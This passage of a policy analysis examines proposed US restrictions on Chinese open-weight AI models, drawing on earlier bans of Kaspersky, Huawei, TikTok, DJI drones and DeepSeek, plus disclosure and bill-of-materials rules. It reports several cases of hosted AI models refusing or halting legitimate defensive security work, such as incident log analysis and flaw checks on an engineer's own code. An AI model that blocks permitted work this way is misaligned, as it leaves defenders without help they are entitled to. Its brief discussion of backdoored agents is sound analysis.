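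The case is good evidence that a capable self-hosted model can be a security tool, and that an ordinary account with a closed provider doesn't fully replace it. It is much weaker evidence that the model has to be Chinese. Hugging Face did not report trying gpt-oss or any other American open-weight model. Such a model would have run on the same servers without a provider's filters and kept the log just as private. It might have refused some requests because of its training, or made more mistakes analyzing such a long log. Hugging Face could settle this by giving the same log to several open models and comparing their results with the timeline it now has.

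Vetted access might also have helped. OpenAI had offered it since February (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026) and said that approved defenders met fewer refusals in work such as malware analysis. It added Hugging Face to the programme only after the intrusion. Earlier approval might have prevented the refusals, but the stolen credentials in the log would still have gone to an outside company, OpenAI, whose models had stolen them.

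Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to choose and check a capable model to run on their own servers before an attack. David Sacks went further, using the incident to argue that the United States should stop limiting its own models on tasks that Chinese ones handle. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious files during an attack. Hugging Face depends on open models and would lose business under a ban, but the refusals it met are consistent with what other defenders had reported.

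### What closed providers have changed since

In August, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for vetted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in a test, the model answered 95 per cent of requests for advanced security work, such as getting past a login system or combining several flaws into one attack. The public GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 per cent. Defenders in the lower of the programme's two tiers get GPT-5.6 Sol without its outer filters, and that version answered only 2 per cent.

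Those requests were more aggressive than Hugging Face's, so the figures don't measure how often the lower tier would refuse to read an attack log. But they show that removing outer filters may change little when the model itself is trained to refuse. OpenAI also let companies such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and IBM build the models into their products and services, so a firm without its own approval could hire an approved company after an attack.

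At the same time, OpenAI tightened access to its strongest models. Forlini (2026) reported on 1 September, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, that the company had restricted the advanced hacking features of its next model, Astra.

Anthropic followed in October with an enlarged, three-tier Cyber Verification Program. *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes what each tier covers, and *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), from KIberblick, a German site for IT professionals, gives the target decision times.

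| Anthropic tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, maintainers of open-source software, established researchers | Two days |
| Red Team | Also authorised attacks on a client's or the firm's own systems | Organisations only | Up to two weeks |
| Specialized | Tests of power grids, flight systems and payment networks | A small group that Anthropic vets with the US government | Not stated |

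The Defense tier covers the kind of work Hugging Face needed. A firm that applies in advance would now have a much better chance of getting help from a closed model. But the intruders at Hugging Face spread through its servers in a weekend, so even a two-day decision could come too late for a firm that applied only after discovering an attack.

KIberblick also reports that members of Anthropic's programme must let the company keep their data, with rare exceptions for organisations. This removes one of the benefits Hugging Face got from GLM-5.2. Security staff may hesitate to give an outside company, even one they trust, a list of their employer's unfixed security flaws.

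For customers who haven't applied, little has changed. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that Anthropic's public models "block most cyber work" and that the company is trying to reduce mistaken blocks on secure coding. In November, a software engineer asked Claude to look for simple security flaws in the engineer's own project. Claude found one that a one-line change would fix, but then the safeguards stopped the session. The engineer finished the work with GLM-5.3, hosted in the European Union. Anthropic's rules allow people to test their own systems, as KIberblick notes, but a filter can't determine who owns a project.

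That is one person's account, though more than 500 votes on the programmers' forum Hacker News suggest that the complaint was familiar. It also shows how a ban could lead engineers to use the models it prohibits. An engineer whose approved tool refuses a legitimate job has a strong reason to try an unapproved one, and in security work the most capable alternative may be Chinese.

### Products with an undeclared base

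A firm can also replace a Chinese model with a product built on one. The clearest known example is Composer 2, which Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, released as its own model on 19 March 2026. An independent developer then found that it was built on a Moonshot model, which the House chairmen identified as Kimi K2.5, according to ComplexDiscovery. Anysphere has since publicly acknowledged that it built Composer 2 on Kimi, and it also states this in its technical report.

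Anysphere's own training may have changed Kimi K2.5 a great deal. But if researchers had found a serious flaw in Kimi K2.5 before it was known to be the base of Composer 2, customers' security teams would not have known to check Composer 2 for the same flaw.

People can lose track of a derivative model's origin even when nobody hides it. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, released a tool for customising open models. Eight of the models it offered were Alibaba's Qwen models, The Wire China reported. An American company could use the tool to train one of them on its own data, rename the result and run it on servers in the United States. Within a year, new staff might think of it as the company's own model, although most of what determines its behaviour would still come from Alibaba.

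Nobody knows how common undeclared base models are, because the only known cases are those that somebody uncovered. Outsiders can sometimes recognise a base model from unusual behaviour, the way it divides words, or a name left in the software, but a supplier can hide it by removing many of these signs. Outsiders also can't compare the weights of a closed product like Composer 2 with those of other models, because customers never receive them.

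A ban would push some suppliers to replace the foreign models in their products and others to hide them. A company that admits to using Kimi today risks some embarrassment, but under a ban it could lose its customers and face penalties, so it would have more reason to keep it secret. Large suppliers with lawyers and government contracts would probably switch to a different base model. Small suppliers and those selling from abroad would run less risk by keeping quiet. A firm that moved from knowingly using Qwen to buying a product with a hidden foreign model would be worse off, because it would have the same kind of model but could no longer inspect it.

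### Unapproved use by staff

Employees often use AI tools without their employer's permission, a practice that security staff call "shadow AI". The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's rules, for example by putting company information into a public tool such as ChatGPT.

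The survey is good evidence that rules about AI are widely ignored, because it is large and people have little reason to confess to something they haven't done. But it doesn't reliably show how many firms would secretly keep a barred model, since someone who once pasted a customer's email into ChatGPT counts the same as someone who uses a forbidden tool every day. Its figure of "almost half" therefore can't simply be used as the share of firms that hide their use in the hypothetical ban, which does harm once that share exceeds 22.5 per cent.

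IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* tries to measure the damage from shadow AI at 600 organisations, all of which had suffered a data breach. One in five had a breach involving shadow AI, though that share doesn't apply to companies in general. Breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations where shadow AI was common than where it was rare or absent. This doesn't prove that shadow AI raised the cost, because firms that fail to control their staff's AI tools are probably careless about passwords and updates too.

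Both studies mostly concern chat apps, which anyone can open in a browser. A model built into a product is harder to hide from an employer, because a self-hosted assistant that serves thousands of customers needs servers, a budget and colleagues to maintain it. A large company like DoorDash, which has to answer auditors and government inquiries, could hardly run one in secret. Small experiments are easier to miss, and DoorDash's count of 25 model families excludes any that cost less than $5,000 to run.

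Network records would miss much of this. A company can log which AI websites its staff visit, and security firms sell reports based on such logs. But downloading a model appears as only one large transfer, and the model can then run on a laptop without a network connection. An engineer who brings in a renamed copy on a drive may leave no trace. Logs therefore show use of DeepSeek's app far better than use of its weights.

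Legal penalties would deter many people who ignore an employer's policy, so what users did after the bans on TikTok and Kaspersky's antivirus software is closer evidence of how people respond to a legal ban. But a small firm's management could decide to ignore the law for the whole firm, whereas an employee who breaks company policy does so alone. No survey or network study appears to have measured how often firms secretly run self-hosted models in this way. Unapproved use would probably be common among individuals and small teams, and much rarer in the large systems where a failure would affect the most people.

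Hidden use can also outlast the person who started it. An engineer who secretly built a program on Qwen may leave, and a colleague may inherit it without knowing that it uses Qwen. Firms can reduce this risk by giving staff an approved tool that meets their needs. That would be harder if a ban left firms with an expensive model or one that refuses ordinary security work.

### Doing without AI

A firm that stops using AI for a job removes the risk of hijacking, backdoors and invented answers in that job. This is sensible for an experiment or a small convenience, where the firm loses little. It is less practical where the model handles a lot of work. At an assumed but plausible rate of 60 exchanges per person per day, Airbnb would need more than 1,300 people on duty to replace an assistant that handles 80,000 a day. It would more likely buy another model or let customers wait.

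People also make mistakes, and criminals have long tricked support staff into handing over other customers' accounts. But a thousand employees seldom all fail in the same way on the same day. Ordinary software with fixed rules is even safer for simple jobs, such as sending a refund request to the right department, because engineers can read and test the rules.

Giving up AI is most dangerous in cyber defence, where attackers would go on using it. Hugging Face's staff used AI to analyse the log in hours. Doing it by hand would have taken days, and in that time they would not have known which of the stolen passwords and keys still worked.

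## What happened after earlier bans on foreign software and equipment

No government appears to have imposed a general ban on private firms running foreign models on their own machines, so there is no direct evidence of how firms would respond. But governments have restricted foreign antivirus software, telephone equipment, drones and apps. The relevant facts about each ban are what danger officials alleged, how strong their evidence was, what users switched to, how long the switch took, and whether anyone later checked whether systems had become safer.

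### Kaspersky and the federal removal order of 2017

Kaspersky is an antivirus company based in Moscow. Antivirus software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so it can read every file on the machine. It also needs constant updates from its maker, because new malware appears every day. If the maker turned against its customers, by choice or because its government forced it to, it could copy their files or install any software it wanted.

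On 13 September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products. Agencies had 30 days to find the software, 60 to plan its removal and 90 to start carrying out the plan, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* (2017). DHS gave three reasons: some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, Russian law let the intelligence agencies demand the company's help, and the software had very broad access to files.

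The public evidence of actual misuse came from the press. In October 2017, newspapers reported that Russian government hackers had used Kaspersky's software to find and steal classified files from the home computer of someone who worked for the National Security Agency. Israeli intelligence had reportedly watched them do it. Kaspersky denied helping Russian spies.

Members of Congress asked about these reports at a hearing that November, published as the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *A Survey of Compliance with the DHS Directive* (2018). Jeanette Manfra, the DHS official in charge of cybersecurity, would not discuss the National Security Agency case in public. She said DHS had no conclusive evidence that Kaspersky's products had led to a breach of federal systems, though it was still checking. She agreed that the press reports, if true, would be evidence of ties to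 the Russian government. The reports described a particular theft from a particular machine, which is more than anyone has publicly produced against a Chinese open-weight model.

Kaspersky sued over the ban and lost. In 2018, a federal appeals court held that Congress, which had by then put the ban into law, was taking a precaution rather than punishing the company. The court found that Congress had ample evidence of a potential threat, according to Justia's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018). The government therefore did not have to prove that Kaspersky had done anything wrong.

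Finding the software took more work than replacing it. By the time of the hearing, 96 of 102 agencies had reported, and about 15 per cent of those, or roughly 14, had found Kaspersky on their systems. Manfra said it had probably come bundled with something else in most cases, such as a new computer. NASA had no record of buying a Kaspersky product, but between 2013 and 2017 it found and removed copies on a few machines. The six agencies that had not reported were very small, some with only six to ten staff, and lacked the tools to search their systems.

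The order covered products sold under Kaspersky's name. Manfra confirmed that DHS had not yet dealt with Kaspersky code built into other companies' products. An agency could therefore comply fully and still run Kaspersky code, much as a firm that stopped using Kimi could keep using Composer 2.

Some Kaspersky software apparently remained on government computers for years after DHS ordered federal agencies to remove it. In *The Impact of the Kaspersky Ban*, Umbelino and Olcott of Bitsight, a company that rates other companies' security, counted the organisations whose computers were contacting Kaspersky's update servers in the summer of 2024. They found dozens of American government bodies, including several federal agencies, nearly seven years after the order. Some of these contacts may have come from security staff studying Kaspersky's servers, which the method cannot distinguish from ordinary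 use.

### The 2024 prohibition

In June 2024, the Commerce Department extended the ban to the whole country. It used supply-chain powers created in 2019, which officials also considered using against Chinese models in 2025. The Justice Department had asked for the review in August 2021, so the decision took almost three years.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) sets out the Commerce Department's case for banning Kaspersky software. Kaspersky was subject to Russian law and did not dispute that it had to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service. Its software could collect sensitive data and make it available to Russia, and the company could install malware on customers' machines or withhold the updates that protected them. The published text describes these risks but no proven case of misuse. The case against Chinese open-weight models also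 rests on a government's legal power to compel a developer and the developer's technical ability to do harm, though that ability is much more limited when the developer cannot access the firm's copy of the model.

The department wrote that the danger lay in whether Kaspersky's products "can be used strategically to cause harm to the United States", not in how well they caught viruses. It did not try to show that Kaspersky's customers would be safer without them. The products seem to catch viruses well. *AV-TEST Awards 2025 for Kaspersky* (Selinger, 2026) announced that AV-TEST, a German laboratory that compares antivirus products, had given Kaspersky awards again for 2025. A customer of no interest to Russian intelligence could thus have become less safe by obeying the ban, even if the country as a whole became safer.

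Kaspersky had to stop making new agreements with Americans on 20 July 2024. From 29 September, it could no longer send updates to existing customers or run its data-collecting network on American machines, and no other company could resell its software or build it into a product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. Prohibition* explains that the Commerce Department delayed the end of updates to give customers time to find an alternative, and they had just over three months to do so. Kaspersky started closing its American business on 20 July, according to Fortune's *Kaspersky shutters US operations after government software ban* (2024).

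The rule restricted Kaspersky and its resellers but did not forbid customers to keep running the software. The department relied on the end of updates to make it useless. One of the dangers the department had cited was that Russia might withhold updates and leave American users open to attack, but the rule left anyone who kept the software after 29 September exposed in the same way.

### The automatic move to UltraAV

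Kaspersky arranged to move its roughly one million American customers to UltraAV, an antivirus brand owned by the American company Pango Group. It told them by email in early September. On 19 September, an update removed Kaspersky from their Windows computers and installed UltraAV in its place.

Many customers had missed the email and saw no on-screen warning, so some thought their computers had a virus. SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky's US Exit Sparks Outrage as UltraAV Takes Over Systems Without Consent* describes complaints that UltraAV deleted folders, blocked legitimate programs and came back after users had removed it. Nobody knows how many people had such problems, since the complaints come from online forums. Both companies replied that they had emailed every customer with a valid address. Pango Group added that the automatic switch was meant to avoid leaving customers unprotected.

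That is a reasonable aim, because people who ignore an email about their antivirus software would probably also have ignored the end of its updates. But after the switch, a company that many of them had never heard of controlled a program with complete access to their computers. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, took the switch as proof that the government had been right to worry about Kaspersky, writing that "they had total control of your machine."

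UltraAV may also have been a worse antivirus program. All About Cookies' *UltraAV Review 2025* found that it "didn't catch very much" and that users had to turn on real-time protection themselves. If that protection was also off on the computers that switched automatically, customers who followed the companies' advice that no action was required would have had no continuous protection. However, All About Cookies is a consumer review site, not a testing laboratory, and the copy it reviewed in 2025 may have behaved differently from those that arrived in the 2024 update.

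People can switch away from foreign software in an orderly way. In 2017, when private customers could still legally buy Kaspersky, some American stores stopped selling it and helped their customers replace it. Best Buy gave subscribers 45 days to exchange it for free and offered to uninstall it. Consumer Reports wrote that Office Depot and OfficeMax would remove it, scan the computer for viruses and install a year of McAfee's antivirus software, all for free. These customers chose to switch and knew what they were getting.

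### How many kept running it

The best figures on use after the 2024 ban also come from Bitsight. Umbelino and Olcott, in *The Aftermath of the Kaspersky Ban*, counted again on 30 November, two months after updates had ended. Of the American organisations that had been contacting Kaspersky's servers in April, 42 per cent were still doing so. More than 1,000 organisations were still connecting, including 19 government agencies. That fits the summer count of 2,540, since 42 per cent of 2,540 is about 1,070.

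The 42 per cent figure is better evidence of neglect than of defiance. Keeping the software was legal for these organisations, so many had nothing to hide. An organisation also counts the same whether one forgotten laptop or every computer in the building contacts the servers. The figure therefore does not show what share of firms would hide their use of a banned AI model. Neglect still matters, because a product that nobody remembers installing gets no attention when it becomes dangerous.

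Use of Kaspersky software also fell in countries that had not banned it. Worldwide, the number of organisations contacting Kaspersky's servers each month dropped from nearly 22,000 in April to about 8,000 in November. In Germany, where the government had only issued a warning, the number fell by 69 per cent, more than in the United States.

The German warning dated from March 2022, so the organisations that still used Kaspersky in April 2024 had already ignored it for two years. Their later decision to drop Kaspersky therefore does not show that a warning works better than a ban. The American ban is the obvious candidate for what changed their minds, because a company that loses a large market looks like a risky supplier everywhere. Open weights would be less affected, since a firm that has already downloaded Qwen does not depend on Alibaba staying in business.

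None of these figures measures security. Bitsight counted connections to update servers, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of infections or breaches before and after the ban. Researchers could compare American organisations that gave up Kaspersky in 2024 with similar Canadian ones that kept it, to see whether infections rose more in one group. That study would still miss the main harm the ban was meant to prevent, which was espionage or sabotage that might never have happened even without the ban.

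### Huawei and ZTE

In 2012, the House intelligence committee warned that products from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telephone network equipment, threatened American networks. The committee published no example of a backdoor. It publicly argued that the companies could not show they were independent of the Chinese state, which might use the equipment to spy on calls or shut networks down.

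The best public technical evidence came from Britain, where staff at a Huawei-funded, government-supervised centre could read the company's source code. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious and widespread flaws in how Huawei wrote its software. British officials did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the flaws. The centre also struggled to confirm that the code it inspected was the code running in British networks. An auditor of open weights can avoid that problem by using a hash to check whether a firm runs the same file the auditor examined, but cannot read weights the way the centre's staff read source code.

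After the 2012 warning, some American carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying the equipment because it was affordable and worked, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The large national carriers mostly avoided it. Congress did not require carriers to remove the equipment from subsidised networks until 2020, and it set aside $1.9 billion to replace it.

The Federal Communications Commission, which ran the programme, approved costs of nearly $5 billion but had only enough money to refund carriers about 40 per cent of that. Many carriers could not finish the work and asked for more time. Some warned that they might have to switch off parts of their networks before they could replace them. Congress provided the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, more than twelve years after the first warning.

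Carriers moved to equipment from suppliers such as Ericsson and Nokia. Until they finished, many of them ran their old Huawei equipment with less support, because American export restrictions had made it harder for Huawei to help maintain it. A temporary licence that allowed such work lapsed in August 2020. Kaspersky's remaining users had a similar problem. When a government declares a product dangerous and cuts off repairs before users can replace it, the product becomes more dangerous until they do.

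In May 2020, the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British officials concluded that this would force Huawei to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, and that they could no longer vouch for the security of the redesigned equipment. In July, they told carriers to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

No one appears to have measured whether the rural carriers suffered fewer intrusions after replacing their equipment. Officials disclosed the most serious known attack on American telephone networks in 2024. A Chinese state hacking group called Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies, including AT&T and Verizon. The group did not need Huawei equipment to get in, and relied partly on stolen passwords and known flaws in routers from American makers.

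The Salt Typhoon hacks show that a carrier could conclude little about its safety from having no Chinese equipment. Updating routers and protecting passwords would have done more against this group than any rule about country of origin. Removing Huawei equipment may still have been useful, since a hostile maker could have given the hackers a way in that was easier to use and harder to detect.

### TikTok, RedNote and DJI drones

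In 2024, Congress passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or face a ban. Officials feared that China could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. The evidence about data collection was fairly good, since ByteDance had admitted in 2022 that employees had used the app to track journalists. But the government told the courts that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, mainly because of the concern about data collection.

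Many users had already chosen a substitute that was worse by the law's own standard. Shortly before the deadline, more than 700,000 people joined RedNote, a Chinese social network called Xiaohongshu in China, in two days, a person close to the company told Reuters. TikTok had moved its American users' data onto servers run by the American company Oracle, while RedNote was built for users in China and kept its data there. TikTok went offline late on 18 January and returned the next day, after the incoming president promised to delay enforcing the law. Interest in RedNote then fell.

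The move was partly a protest, and it was too brief to show where users would have settled. But it illustrates a weakness of rules that name a single company. A firm that had to give up only DeepSeek could replace it the same afternoon with Qwen or Kimi, which its security staff might know less about. A rule covering all Chinese developers would prevent that switch, but not a switch to derivatives with no stated origin.

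Approved substitutes for drones from the Chinese company DJI could not always do the same jobs. Officials feared that DJI's drones might send pictures and flight data to China. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that police departments, farmers, surveyors and the operators of power lines and pipelines all relied on DJI by the time the government restricted new foreign-made models and components in December 2025. Owners could keep flying the drones they already had.

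The Interior Department had tried a quicker change in January 2020, when it grounded its fleet of about 800 drones, except in emergencies, because of worries that Chinese parts put data at risk. An internal memo reported in the press later that year warned that fire crews would have to light controlled burns from crewed aircraft, which puts the lives of the people on board at greater risk. An assessment limited to cybersecurity would have missed this danger. An AI ban could have a similar effect if, for instance, a hospital lost a tool that helped staff notice urgent cases and had no replacement.

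### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Several governments restricted DeepSeek within weeks after it released its R1 model in January 2025. Most of these measures applied to the app and website, which send everything a user types to the company's servers.

| Country | Date | Who had to comply | What the measure covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | DeepSeek | Its handling of Italian users' data, through the app and website |
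| South Korea | February to April 2025 | DeepSeek | New downloads of the app |
| Taiwan | January 2025 | Government bodies, public schools and critical infrastructure | Use of DeepSeek's services |
| Australia | February 2025 | Government bodies | DeepSeek's products, apps and web services on government systems and devices |
| United States | July 2026, published in October | Federal civilian agencies | DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products developed with them |

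The Italian and South Korean authorities enforce data protection law, and the danger they alleged was easy to demonstrate. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it kept users' data in China. The Italian authority acted after DeepSeek gave an answer to its questions that the authority considered inadequate. The South Korean authority found that DeepSeek had passed users' data to other companies without the users' consent. The app returned to South Korean app stores in late April, after DeepSeek had changed its policy. People who already had the app could use it while it was unavailable for download.

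Neither measure restricted the weights, so a company in Milan or Seoul could still host R1. That limit made sense because the regulators were concerned with the flow of personal data. The Australian wording is broader, since a downloaded model could count as a DeepSeek "product", but it applies only to the government.

The American order is the broadest. DHS told civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and to remove its products, along with other companies' products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies may ask for exceptions, and the order does not cover their national security systems. The order is dated 24 July, but the government did not publish it until 20 October, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026).

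The clause on other companies' products goes beyond the Kaspersky order of 2017, which covered only products under Kaspersky's own name. It seems to include a derivative that an American supplier has fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights and runs in Virginia. Read broadly, it might also include ordinary software whose programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the code. An agency could not detect that by examining the product, so it would have to ask the supplier, who might not know either.

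Nobody appears to have measured what government staff in any of these countries used instead of DeepSeek, or whether their systems became safer. The change was probably small for most staff, because DeepSeek's app had been popular for only a few weeks and other chat apps could do the same things.

### What comparison groups show about evasion

The most careful research on an AI ban examines an earlier action by the same Italian data protection authority, which led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks from the end of March 2023. Other European countries kept access, so economists could compare Italian users with similar people there.

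*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Italian programmers' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two days of Italy's ban, but the study found no effect after that. Over the same period, Italian searches for VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, rose about 52 percentage points above what other countries' figures would predict. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals where its users are, rose by 9.4 percentage points.

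The natural explanation is that programmers needed two days to find a way round the block. But some of the 50 per cent fall may be chance or a brief distraction, because ChatGPT was only four months old and half of all Italian programming is unlikely to have depended on it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) also found that the ban's effects faded towards the end of its sample, and it examined VPN searches and Tor use in 25 European Union countries for signs that users were adapting.

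Searches do not reveal who was evading the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) points out that the rise in VPN searches covers all Italian internet users, not just programmers. It also explains how evasion distorts any estimate of a ban's effect. If a share c of the people in the study keep using the banned product, and the ban has no effect on them, then

measured effect = true effect × (1 − c)

If a ban cuts the output of those who obey it by 40 per cent, but half of the group evades it, a study of the whole group will find a fall of only 20 per cent. A small measured effect can therefore mean either that the ban had little effect on those who obeyed it or that few obeyed it.

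The same problem would arise in a study of whether a ban on Chinese models had improved security. If 30 per cent of firms secretly kept using the models with no change in their risk, and the rest had 20 per cent fewer breaches, breaches would fall by an average of 14 per cent. The fall would be smaller if hidden use was more dangerous than open use. Researchers would need to know which firms had obeyed, but firms that hadn't would be unlikely to admit it.

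Users evading the Italian block had to disguise each connection, because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers. A firm that has copied a model's weights can run the model without connecting to anyone, so it could evade a ban without any technical skill, by not disclosing that it uses the model.

### How far self-hosted weights resemble these products

The Kaspersky ban is the closest legal precedent, because officials have considered using the same power and the same kind of argument to restrict Chinese models. The products are very different technically, however.

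| Product | Access to the user's systems | Can the supplier change it remotely? | What happens if the supplier is cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky's antivirus software | Complete | Yes, daily | Protection gets steadily worse |
| Huawei's and ZTE's equipment | Traffic on the network | Often, through updates and maintenance | It works, but repairs become harder |
| TikTok or DeepSeek's app | What users enter and their phones allow | Yes | It stops working |
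| Self-hosted weights | Whatever the firm grants | No | They work as before |

Kaspersky's remote connection to customers' computers was central to the case against it. Commerce rejected the company's offer to change its American operations and staff because employees in Russia would still have had access to those computers. The switch to UltraAV then showed that Kaspersky could replace the software on a million computers overnight. Alibaba could not do this to Airbnb's copies of Qwen, even under pressure from Beijing.

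By default, a model also has no access to the machine's files and only receives and returns text. This difference shrinks when a firm turns the model into an agent. A coding agent that can read a company's files, use its passwords and run commands has almost as much power over the machine as antivirus software does, and the company grants it that power without any hacking. Kaspersky is therefore a fair comparison for a backdoored agent, but a poor one for a model that only summarises support calls.

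The Commerce Department's 2024 Kaspersky ban did not forbid Americans to use the software, but it worked gradually because antivirus software loses its value without updates. A copy of GLM-5.2 will summarise documents in 2030 exactly as it does now, so a rule that only stopped Zhipu from supplying Americans would put no pressure on a firm to replace the model. The rule would have to forbid its use.

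Frozen weights become less safe in one respect, because they lack the defences against hijacking that developers train into later versions. A firm that secretly kept an old version after a ban would be less likely to move to an improved one, since it could be caught each time it downloaded a new version. It could still update its loader and other software, because most of that comes from American companies and volunteers.

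Officials would also find it harder to tell whether a ban on open-weight models was working. Bitsight could count Kaspersky's remaining users because every copy of the software contacted Kaspersky's servers. Self-hosted models don't contact any outside server, so nobody could produce an equivalent of the 42 per cent figure. If downloads from American sites stopped, officials might conclude that use had stopped too.

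Deleting weights is at least simpler than replacing a radio on a tower. At the 2017 hearing, a congressman cited an expert's advice to replace the hard drive of any computer that had run Kaspersky, because uninstalling the program might leave parts of it behind. Weights are data, and deleting them leaves no part of the model that can run. But any insecure code the model has already written stays in the firm's products.

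### The committees' case for acting early

The House committees accept that a model is unlike a radio, but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that tracing a model's descendants is "far harder than locating a piece of equipment" because engineers can copy, change and rename it. Removing Huawei equipment took years and cost about $5 billion even though officials could find it, so removing Chinese models later could take longer and cost more. The chairmen conclude from the cases of Huawei, ZTE and DJI that "the warning came early" and the response came far too late.

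Bans often come years after officials first become concerned. By Manfra's account, officials were already concerned about Kaspersky in 2014, three years before the federal order and ten before the national ban. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US order to purge Acronis tied to years of scrutiny* that in late October 2026, after scrutiny under several administrations, DHS ordered agencies to remove software made by Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with alleged Russian ties.

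Whether acting early is cheaper depends on how likely it is that removal will prove necessary. Let C_now be the cost of removing the models today, including the value that firms lose by doing without them in the meantime. Let C_later be the cost of removing them in a few years, including any harm they do before then, and p the probability that the government will eventually have good reason to remove them. Early removal is worthwhile if

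C_now < p × C_later

If waiting would make removal four times as expensive, acting now saves money on average only if p, the chance that the product will eventually have to be removed, is above 25 per cent. The committees look back only at products that the government did decide to remove, for which p is 1 by definition. They leave out foreign products that officials worried about but never had to remove, and including those would make waiting look better.

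The cost of removing Chinese AI models may not grow with delay as it did for Huawei equipment. Carriers expect to keep a radio on a tower for ten years or more, so every Huawei purchase after 2012 added to the cost of removal. Firms replace AI models far more often. DoorDash said it could give up most of its Chinese models almost at once, and a company that moves to a better model every year will have stopped using today's Qwen before a slow-moving ban takes effect. Its next model may also be Chinese, but replacing it need not cost more than replacing Qwen.

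The committees' argument is much more convincing for products with long lives and many layers of modification. A hospital device or factory controller may contain a small model that nobody plans to update for a decade. A model modified more than once may pass through several suppliers, each of whom knows only the previous one. In those cases, copies multiply while knowledge of their origin is lost, and a ban in 2030 would face both problems.

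Between 2013 and 2017, NASA found Kaspersky on machines for which it had no record of buying it. When the federal government ordered agencies to remove the software, some very small agencies lacked the tools to search their own systems. Both problems came from poor records of what was installed. An early ban on foreign open-weight models would not entirely avoid such problems, because the weights are already public and many firms already have them. A firm that has renamed its copy of Qwen and lost track of it could not obey a ban on it, no matter when the ban took effect.

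## Rules that stop short of a ban

A firm that does not know which models it uses could not comply with a ban or with milder rules, so some narrower proposals start with better record-keeping. Others would set conditions on how a model is used or fund an alternative to it.

A hypothetical travel company shows how these rules would differ in practice. The company answers customers' questions with an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen. Its engineers downloaded a compressed copy of the model, fine-tuned it on old support conversations, and now run it on servers rented from an American cloud company. The assistant can look up bookings and issue refunds. The company has no contract with Alibaba, sends it no data, and does no government work.

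### Lists of what is inside a product

Smalley reports that the House committees recommend a provenance standard and an AI bill of materials, which is a list of the parts inside a product. For the travel company's assistant, the list could give the exact version of Qwen, the file's hash, who compressed it, the data used for fine-tuning and the version of the loader. A provenance standard would specify what each entry must contain, so customers could compare lists from different suppliers.

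A list helps when someone discovers a flaw, though it does not make the assistant harder to hijack. Suppose 1,000 firms run a model with a newly published flaw, and attackers break into 2 per cent of the exposed firms each month. About 114 firms will suffer a breach if they take six months to find out that they have the model, compared with about five if they take a week. The benefit is the same whether the flaw is in gpt-oss or Qwen, and the rule does not push firms towards any particular substitute.

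An honest list would have shown Cursor's customers that Composer 2 was built on a Moonshot model before an outsider worked it out. But if one supplier leaves out the base model, every later supplier may unknowingly repeat the omission. Compressed files would also need much better records than those Liu and Tsai found.

A firm's willingness to keep an accurate list depends on who will see it. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, proposed that contractors identify every AI system they use to perform a contract, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). Contractors would be giving that information to a customer, which can ask questions about it and has no particular reason to embarrass them.

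### Public disclosure

The disclosure plan that Reuters reported in November would be harsher, because companies such as Airbnb would have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story, describes the aim as a "name and shame" campaign. It was unclear whether officials would make the plan a formal rule. Moolenaar welcomed the plan as "an important step in managing the potential risks".

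A disclosure rule could improve companies' records, because they would have to look for Chinese models before they could list them. It could also make records worse by discouraging companies from looking. A company that questions all its suppliers may find more Chinese models that it has to disclose, while one that asks nothing can truthfully say that it knows of none. Penalties for failing to make reasonable checks would reduce the advantage of not asking, but officials would first have to find the companies that hadn't checked.

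The travel company would have to post the same notice whether it had spent a year testing its assistant or deployed it in an afternoon. It could remove the notice by switching to an American open-weight model it had never tested. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved American service providers, "keeping data and operations separate and protected", which would be more useful for customers to know. A fairer rule would cover models from every country and require companies to describe such protections.

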